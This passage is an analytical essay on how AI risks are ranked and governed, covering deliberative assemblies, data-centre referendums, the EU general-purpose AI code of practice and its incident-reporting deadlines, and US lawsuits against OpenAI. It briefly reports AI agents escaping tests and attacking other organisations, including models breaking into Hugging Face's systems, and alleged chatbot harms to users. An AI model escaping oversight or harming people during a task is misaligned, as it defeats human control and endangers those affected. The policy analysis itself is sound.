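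The director can use different procedures for different kinds of risk. Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, proposed three strategies. When experts understand a danger well enough to estimate it, regulators should calculate and compare costs. If the probability or the possible damage is deeply uncertain, they should take precautions, such as containing the technology and watching it closely. Where people disagree about what is at stake, or don't trust those in charge, regulators should arrange a public discussion.

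Each of the director's problems needs more than one of these approaches. For AI-assisted weapons, measuring how much a model helps a novice requires calculation, which is done rather secretively, and precaution is needed because nobody knows how many novices will try. Values matter less here than elsewhere because hardly anyone wants the novice to succeed, but they become important again once the safeguards start to block honest medical research.

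Loss of control should be handled mostly through precaution. Testers can count how often a model gets around a safeguard in the laboratory, but they can't turn that count into the chance of a worldwide disaster, which is why the researcher and the doctor still disagree so much. Precaution doesn't determine how much medical progress the director should give up, though, and the doctor's patients have as much right to an opinion on that as any engineer.

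For biased decisions, the first step is to calculate how often the screening program wrongly refuses applicants from each group, which a statistician can do. But if 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another would fall behind with the rent, and the program predicts this accurately, it can't both refuse the same share of each group and refuse only the people who would fall behind, and all of them. The director can't work out which option is fair by measurement, but might through public discussion. The lawyer would rightly object, though, to any discussion in which a majority could vote to go on treating her clients illegally.

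Job losses from AI raise questions of evidence, uncertainty and fairness. Economists can count the jobs already lost, but they disagree about the cause, and nobody knows how quickly more will follow. The most bitter disagreement is over who should pay, which should be settled through public debate and bargaining between unions and employers.

So the scheme works better for sorting questions than for sorting risks, and it leaves somebody with the power to sort. Klinke and Renn named their classes of risk after figures from Greek myth. "Cassandra" covers severe and likely dangers that people ignore because the damage comes late, and "Medusa" covers dangers that terrify people though experts think them minor. The researcher would put loss of control under Cassandra, and the doctor might put it under Medusa. Klinke and Renn recommend discussion for both classes, so the director could at least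 start one. But the discussion would aim to alert people to a danger in one case and to reassure them in the other, and she would have to choose between those aims when she invited people to it.

In *The Coming of Age of Risk Governance* (2021), Klinke and Renn put more weight than in their earlier work on combining technical expertise with practical experience. That combination suits the sorting problem, because a tenant or a nurse may notice a value judgement that a statistician has treated as a calculation.

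### Four ways to decide

The director could delegate the decision to experts, let organised groups bargain over it, convene an assembly of citizens chosen by lot, or hold a referendum. They differ in whom they listen to and who can stop a decision:

| Procedure | Who is heard | Who can block a decision | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert delegation | Appointed specialists | The specialists, or whoever appoints them | Long accident records in aviation, none for AI catastrophe |
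| Stakeholder bargaining | Groups organised enough to be invited | Any group whose consent the rules require | AI events have produced recommendations, with little sign yet of their effect |
| Citizens' assembly | A varied sample of people willing to attend | Usually nobody, because it only advises | Participants learn, and some change their minds |
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | The majority | American votes on data centres in 2026 |

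Most people in two surveys didn't want to leave the decision to companies or chance, but they disagreed about who should make it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that more than half of both American voters and AI experts wanted treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-profits to manage AI's risks. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts chose technology companies. In a 2025 survey of French-speaking Switzerland, 31 per cent gave the main responsibility to the Swiss government and only 7 per cent to international organisations, while 27 per cent didn't know. The Swiss survey offered more options, which explains some of the difference, and people's trust in the Swiss government may explain more.

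Bargaining gives the lawyer a seat, which is a great advantage to her because a random sample can easily miss her clients. If the screening program has refused one person in a hundred, a random panel of 40 has a 67 per cent chance of including none of them. Bargaining works worse if every group holds a veto, because nothing changes unless all agree. Without agreement, the screening program would keep rejecting families and the laboratories would keep training models, which would suit the doctor much better than the lawyer or the researcher.

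Stakeholders can also conclude that bargaining among themselves isn't enough. In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh, which produced recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The University of Edinburgh announced the result under the headline *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, which recommends a citizens' assembly, a different procedure from the one the stakeholders had used.

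### Forty people by Lake Geneva

One of the best-documented citizens' panels on AI met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, over two weekends in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a letter and questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers then drew 40 of them by a lottery that adjusted each volunteer's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

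The weighting partly worked. People with university degrees made up 44 per cent of those who answered, 49 per cent of volunteers and 38 per cent of the final group, while people on the political right fell from 11 per cent of those who answered to 8 per cent of the group. Weighting also cannot make up for the people who did not answer, and only about one in 40 of those invited volunteered.

The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and wrote about 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a task force on cybercrime and a label for work made by humans.

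The researcher would notice that the participants included jobs among the five issues but left out loss of control. Before the assembly, 63 per cent of the people surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59 per cent for job losses and 50 per cent for biased decisions. Loss of control appears only in the preamble, where the participants call for limits on AI systems' power to decide for themselves.

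The sessions the organisers describe dealt with the history of AI, the resources it needs, Swiss projects, data security and regulation. People who hear little about a danger such as loss of control are unlikely to write proposals about it, though the participants may have considered it and decided that other matters were more urgent or more within Switzerland's reach. EPFL also supplied the room and the main expert, and one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. Participants left with a more favourable view of AI than when they arrived. They rated EPFL's neutrality very highly, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to influence them. Even so, the director should hold her assembly somewhere other than her own organisation's building.

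Other panels have had safeguards that this one lacked. In 2024, during Belgium's EU presidency, the Belgian Federal Government organised a panel on AI whose members were chosen by lot. It met over three weekends under an oversight committee. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on automated decisions. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people who didn't take part. Using control groups is the right way to find out whether deliberation changed anyone's mind, since opinions about AI were changing anyway.

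Whoever chooses an assembly's subject decides much of what it can put first. The Stanford panel discussed workplaces, health care and housing, so the lawyer's subject was on the agenda. The researcher's subject wasn't, because Colorado's law covers programs that make predictions about people, not the chatbots and agents he fears.

This matters more when the companies under discussion help to run the process. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in a forum on AI agents that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes as the first industry-wide forum of its kind. Companies can learn a lot from such a forum about how people want agents to behave, but much less about whether people want agents.

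Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes between representing people's opinions and giving them standing, meaning the power to contest, revise or veto a decision. Consulting people after the main decisions are fixed gives them no standing. In one of Mushkani's cases, a project on images of public spaces, participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. Majority votes then turned people's judgements into training data. Reviewers preferred the resulting model to the original. But many comparisons had come out neutral, and a neutral answer might have meant that someone was torn or that the picture didn't show enough to judge. An assembly's report can also lose information about why people answered as they did. The director could preserve it by printing the minority's reasons and letting participants rewrite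 the questions.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

A referendum gives voters the veto that most assemblies lack. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

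These votes are good evidence that ordinary people will use a veto over AI when they have one, but they reveal little about how people rank AI's risks. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a higher electricity bill mark the same box. Voting for or against a building also doesn't let people express conditional views, such as that of the doctor, who might accept the building if hospitals got some of the computing power.

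A town's vote on a data centre leaves out many of the people it affects. Turning the data centre away protects the town's water, but the company may build in the next county, where the risk to the world is the same. Patients elsewhere who might have benefited from the computers have no vote. The town is roughly the right group to ask about bills, water and air, but no electorate includes everyone a worldwide catastrophe would affect, though a national referendum would come closer.

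### Signing the same sentence

If the researcher had campaigned in one of those towns, he would have welcomed voters who cared only about their bills. Much of AI politics now works this way, with people supporting the same cause for different reasons. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

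This is an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Stix and Maas recommend, and it isn't necessarily spurious in the way the bill dividing north from south was. The complaint against Anthropic makes sense whether or not self-improving AI turns out to be dangerous, because the company is either adding to the danger by racing to build it or frightening people for nothing.

The signers might have much more trouble agreeing on a remedy. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop building such systems, while an accelerationist may want it to keep building and stop issuing warnings. Both can sign the same statement because it doesn't commit them to any later action.

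Agreements on specific measures last longer, but an opponent can often win over part of the coalition with a concession. Suppose 60 per cent of a town supports restricting data centres: 40 per cent because of electricity bills, 12 per cent because of water and air, and 8 per cent because of AI itself. The developer offers to build and pay for its own power station. If a third of the voters who care about bills change sides, support falls to about 47 per cent and the restriction fails. The offer does nothing for the people worried about AI, and the power station may worsen the air for those worried about pollution.

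New evidence can also break up an alliance, even if nobody makes an offer. The researcher and the union official might both support a pause in training new models. If economists then showed that the call-centre jobs had been lost for reasons other than AI, the union official would stop supporting the pause, even though the chance of catastrophe hadn't changed.

The duty to report AI incidents looks more likely to last, because the lawyer and the researcher each keep benefiting from it every month. Its own staff and budget would make it more secure. When asked why the International Health Regulations exist, given how selfishly states behave, one official interviewed by Nathan and Hyams answered that people naturally concentrate on what is in front of them. Nathan and Hyams take this to mean that a policy with money and a clear structure becomes somewhat resistant to attack. The lawyer should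 make sure that the reporting form still has a place for wrongful refusals by the time the duty has staff and a budget, since the same resistance would make it hard to add one later.

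## How existing rules rank AI risks

In the EU, the reporting form already covers wrongful refusals. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have fifteen days to report that one of their models contributed to breaking a law that protects fundamental rights, such as a law against discrimination. They have two days if the model did lasting damage to a power grid. A director who copied the code into her own rules would also adopt the ranking of harms implied by these deadlines.

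The code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet the extra duties that the AI Act puts on companies making the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but the Act gives little detail on how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced that it wouldn't sign. But regulators will presume that a company following the code is obeying the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and this gives companies a strong reason to sign.

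### Five types of risk and four compulsory ones

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that ranks risks. It has a broad list of risks and a narrow one. The broad list covers risks to safety, public health, public security, fundamental rights and society in general. A company must consider all five types when it lists the dangers its model might pose. The examples include discrimination, privacy, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power, so the list could cover concerns of both the lawyer and the union official.

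The narrow list contains four "specified" risks, which every signatory must assess whatever it thinks of its own model:

- CBRN: helping someone to cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model reliably.
- Cyber offence: making large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging.
- Harmful manipulation: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

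For each of these four risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level. For other risks, it may use different criteria if capability levels don't suit those risks. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, both individually and together.

This works like an acceptance threshold, except that the company chooses it. CSET points out that the company has to do so in advance, which stops it from relaxing its standards just before a launch. A company that began with low standards could keep them if it could justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules.

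### Bias that older models share

A danger on the broad list creates further duties only if the company concludes that it is systemic. To be systemic, it must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. A company doesn't have to apply this test to the four specified risks, because the drafters have already decided that they are systemic.

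Suppose landlords use an old model to screen 10,000 applicants and a new one to screen 10 million, and each model wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred because of ethnic background. The old model wrongly refuses 100 people and the new one 100,000. But the bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities, since the old model is just as biased, so on a strict reading the new model's maker can decide that it isn't a systemic risk. If the new model could also plan an attack on a power grid and the old one couldn't, that danger would easily count as specific to advanced capabilities.

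The lawyer might answer that landlords use the new model so widely because it is more capable. The final code partly supports this, because it treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's reach. But the code lists reach only as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risk, while it lists being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" one.

The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they used the filter to focus those companies on what the most advanced models add to existing dangers. Few people know how to test whether a model helps with bioweapons, so it is sensible to focus their work this way. But because the filter selects harms for being new, it can leave out older harms that are enormous.

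### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required AI developers to assess five selected risks, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Its examples of this risk included models that make high-stakes decisions about many people, and models that pass illegal patterns on to the products other firms build with them. The lawyer suspects both problems in the screening program.

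In March 2025 the drafters cut the list to four. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) put discrimination on a second list of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Companies would have had to assess these risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters wrote that the risks they had left out were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's rules on finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers dominant technology firms.

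A week later a digital-rights group went through those laws one at a time. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that each leaves gaps, and its points are easiest to follow for a small firm that builds a screening program on somebody else's model:

- Under the AI Act, the firm has strict duties only if its program counts as high-risk. Even then, it must deal only with risks that it can reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information, so a bias in the underlying model may escape. The draft also didn't oblige the model's maker to tell the firm how it had checked for bias.
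- The GDPR protects personal data, but regulators decide case by case whether it covers a model.
- The DSA requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The DMA applies only to designated "gatekeepers" and contains no duties specific to fundamental rights.

The argument is convincing about these four laws, but it leaves out ordinary discrimination law, which can apply to landlords whatever software they use. The group also complained that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, but they were on the optional list.

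*Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from other critics including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that companies would now choose among risks that they should have been required to investigate. It also disputed the argument that the code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks. According to the letter, all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse material, and Google's and Meta's left out bias.

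If the letter is right, companies' choices about which dangers to test for were becoming the official ranking. The second draft partly supports this, because its drafters listed "established practice" among their reasons for selecting risks. But they also selected discrimination in that draft, so company practice can't be the whole explanation.

The Act's lead negotiators also objected, arguing in a public letter that systemic risks can come from a model's wide use as well as from its advanced capabilities (cited in Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*). The critics overlapped somewhat, since Lazaro Cabrera works for the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office and Harris signed the civil society letter. But they also had support from industry, with Hugging Face criticising the compulsory list in *EU AI Act* and asking that companies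 be free to focus on more immediate concerns. Cyber offence and loss of control had also become immediate concerns by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The drafters' reading fits the Act's definition better, because the definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and mentions fundamental rights only as one of the things such a risk might damage. But Recital 110, a passage that explains the Act's purpose, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, so it would be strange if the capability requirement almost always excluded them.

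The Center for Democracy & Technology also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against people who used it. This is good evidence that some bias grows with capability, but it doesn't show that only the most advanced models have this bias, which the strict reading requires.

### What changed between March and July

The critics got some of what they wanted in the final text:

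| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | The same four |
| Fundamental rights | On a list "for potential consideration" | One of five types that every company must draw on |
| Assessing other risks | Required if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Required if the company identifies them as systemic after listing and analysing possible risks, with the same filter |
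| Wide use of a model | A possible source of risk | Also counts towards a risk being systemic |
| Capability levels | Compulsory for the four, with at least one level marked unacceptable | Expected for all identified risks, with exceptions outside the four, and at least one level not yet reached |
| Examples of risks to society | Include financial stability and democratic processes | Add concentration of power, and mention economic security in place of financial stability |
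| Serious physical injury | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days |
| Keeping incident records | 3 years | 5 years |

The lawyer's main gain is procedural, since a company must now consider rights before it can conclude that its model's bias isn't systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise and notes that fundamental rights hardly appear in the four specified risks, except in the entry on manipulation.

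The researcher also lost the draft's requirement that a company name a level of each specified risk that it considered unacceptable, at least without safeguards. The Center for Democracy & Technology had praised this requirement as a red line. Under the final text, a company only has to name a level that its model hasn't reached. It could do this by describing a slightly better model and the extra safeguards it would add.

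### Two days for a power grid, fifteen for a refused family

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents start when a company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
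| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The table makes more sense as a ranking of how much harm an early warning could prevent than of how bad the harms are, since it would put a power cut that killed nobody above a death. An attack on one grid may be spreading to the next, and a thief who has a model's weights can publish them within hours. If the screening program refuses the lawyer's 3,000 families evenly over a year, it refuses about eight a day. Even if a report stopped the refusals at once, reporting on the second day instead of the fifteenth would spare about 107 families. That matters, but a spreading blackout could hurt far more people in the same time.

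Urgency doesn't explain the whole table, though. A chatbot whose medical advice killed someone might kill someone else the next day, and its maker would still have ten days to report the first death. In the third draft, the drafters explained that they had made their choices by adapting the AI Act's existing reporting rules for high-risk systems.

The deadlines also cover harms that other definitions of catastrophe miss, such as the 10,000 hospital deaths over five years that wouldn't count under California's law. If that diagnostic program ran on a signatory's model, the signatory would have ten days to report each of the five or six deaths a day. It could combine similar cases in one report, which might make the pattern easier to spot.

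But the company can only report harm it knows about. A hospital would have to suspect the software and tell the firm that sold it, and that firm would have to tell the model's maker. The lawyer's clients are in a worse position, because an unexpected death often leads to an investigation, while a refused family gets a short email. If a company has decided that bias isn't a systemic risk of its model, it has less reason to look for bias, but it could still have fifteen days to report a kind of harm it never had to test for.

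The drafters also ranked risks in their plan for revising the code. They recommended a regular review, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. In the third draft, they had reserved those updates for imminent threats of large-scale, irreversible harm. With a review every two years, the lawyer's next good chance to get discrimination back on the compulsory list would come in 2027.

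### The delayed half of the AI Act

The duties for general-purpose models applied to new models from 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets. One asked companies that the Commission didn't name about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other asked more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data how they were complying with copyright law. So even the office that polices the most dangerous models didn't focus only on catastrophic risk. It also addressed the concerns of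 copyright holders, though neither set seems to have dealt with discrimination.

In October the office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, both companies have signed the code, but some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

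The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and could fine them up to 3 per cent of annual sales. The researcher would welcome the investigations, but the official's reading of the Act should worry him, because if the Act applies to a test only after the model has escaped, that is too late for the worst cases he has in mind.

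The lawyer has to wait longer because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These duties were a large part of the "other laws" that the drafters had relied on when they took discrimination off the compulsory list. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on weapons and loss of control since August 2026, at least sixteen months before the high-risk duties apply.

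The doctor would be pleased if the delay meant fewer checks on her diagnostic tool. The new dates don't show that fear of catastrophe caused the delay, so they don't prove the distraction claim. But they make the drafters' answer much weaker than it was in March 2025. A company had less need to look for bias if a later check would catch it, but that check is now missing.

### A ban with a bigger fine

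The same amendment filled another gap the critics had complained about. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban followed an outcry over such images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

Two of the negotiators who objected to the third draft, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, helped bring about the ban. Lagodinsky says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem, so he decided to target the technology. The critics were therefore right that existing laws didn't do enough about this harm, but lawmakers dealt with it by writing a separate rule, which is closer to what the drafters had recommended than to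 what the critics had asked for.

*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum could be €700 million, against €300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The difference is probably because nobody has a good reason to sell a "nudification" app, whereas a company can try honestly to assess whether its model helps people to build biological weapons and do it badly. The higher fine therefore may not mean that the EU considers selling such an app worse than failing to check for a weapons risk.

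Heavy fines deter only if a regulator can impose them. UA.News, summarizing a Politico report, says that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had no regulator for the AI Act fifteen months after the deadline for appointing one, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

### Lawsuits in the United States

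In the United States, different institutions deal with different harms, with less of a common plan. California's and New York's frontier laws cover catastrophes, setting the threshold at a single incident that harms fifty people or causes $1 billion in damage. Companies' own safety frameworks concentrate on similar dangers. People harmed by AI in other ways mostly have to rely on courts and older laws, including consumer law.

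On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). Their complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

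Courts have an advantage for a pluralist because a judge can decide whether a company broke the law without first deciding how the harm ranks against human extinction. The attorneys general didn't have to show that fifty people had been harmed at once, or persuade the researcher that a teenager's suicide mattered as much as a model escaping human control.

Courts, however, usually act after the damage is done. They could not remedy extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and this is a good reason to aim more of the preventive rules at catastrophic risks. The same reasoning applies to some smaller harms. A court can order a landlord to compensate a family, but it cannot undo a suicide. If regulators leave every harm below the catastrophic level to the courts, they will leave many deaths to a system that usually acts too late to prevent them.

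A lawsuit also depends on someone knowing what happened. Parents can read their child's conversations with a chatbot, but a family refused by a program may never learn that a program was involved. The lawyer can find out by comparing hundreds of refusals, but she would first have to get them from the company.

Companies' own frameworks also have gaps in how they handle catastrophic risk. Reviews that CSET described in 2025 found that hardly any developer had defined how much risk was acceptable. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. If a company leaves bias to the courts because its framework covers weapons, it should at least test its models for weapons risks.

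### Whether separate channels protect everyone

Separate channels have strong advantages. When the director put every harm on one scale, the 3,000 families got almost no weight compared with a small chance of 100 million deaths. If discrimination has its own law, regulator and budget, the lawyer doesn't have to win that comparison again each year. Reserving shares of a single budget works in much the same way, but the EU's arrangement also adds powers that funding alone doesn't provide, such as the power to demand documents.

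On paper, catastrophic risk is also far from dominating the arrangement. The drafters of the code's safety chapter had every reason to ask for a large share of staff, but they endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, out of 200 for the whole team that implements the Act. In the director's terms, that would be 50 units out of 100, compared with 73 for catastrophe in the budget model's standard case. National regulators would add more staff, and most of their work concerns ordinary AI systems.

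In practice, the channels are in very different states at the end of 2026:

| Concern | Main EU rules under the AI Act | Can regulators enforce them yet? | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Duties for the most capable models, with the code as a guide | Yes, since August 2026 | Companies set their own limits, and the rules may not cover tests |
| Unfair refusals | Duties for high-risk systems | No, not before December 2027 | Bias that comes from the underlying model |
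| Sexual images made without consent | The ban | Yes, since December 2026 | Missing or temporary national regulators |
| Job losses | "Economic security" as an example in the code | Only if a company finds the risk systemic | No compulsory assessment |

These rules address the union official's concern least. A call centre that replaces half its staff with AI breaks none of them, and the company that made the model could reasonably say that automation began long before its product. The rules are similarly weak on the slow loss of democracy. The code's broad list includes democratic processes and concentration of power, which is more than the American state laws cover. But a company would have to conclude that its own advanced capabilities were causing the damage, and in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario the damage comes from many companies at once.

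Separate channels for different risks protect pluralism only for people whose channel is already working. The EU's arrangement does this imperfectly for the researcher, and it also does it for victims of deepfakes in countries that have appointed a regulator, but most of what it promises the lawyer is not yet in place. Because the rules on catastrophic risk took effect before those on discrimination, catastrophe got a priority that lawmakers never had to defend. They could always say that discrimination had its own rules.

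One remedy would be to put discrimination back among the specified risks, but companies would then have to define capability levels for a harm that doesn't depend much on capability. It would be a smaller change, and do more good, if a model's maker tested it for bias once and gave the results to all the firms, perhaps a thousand, that build screening programs on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares a general-purpose model to a car engine, which regulators check once rather than in every vehicle that uses it.

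The comparison wouldn't replace each firm's tests of its own program, because a model that treats applicants fairly under one set of instructions may treat them unfairly under another. But the firm would know where to look for unfair treatment, and could do so before December 2027. The researcher would lose very little, since a bias test doesn't need the few people who can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work.
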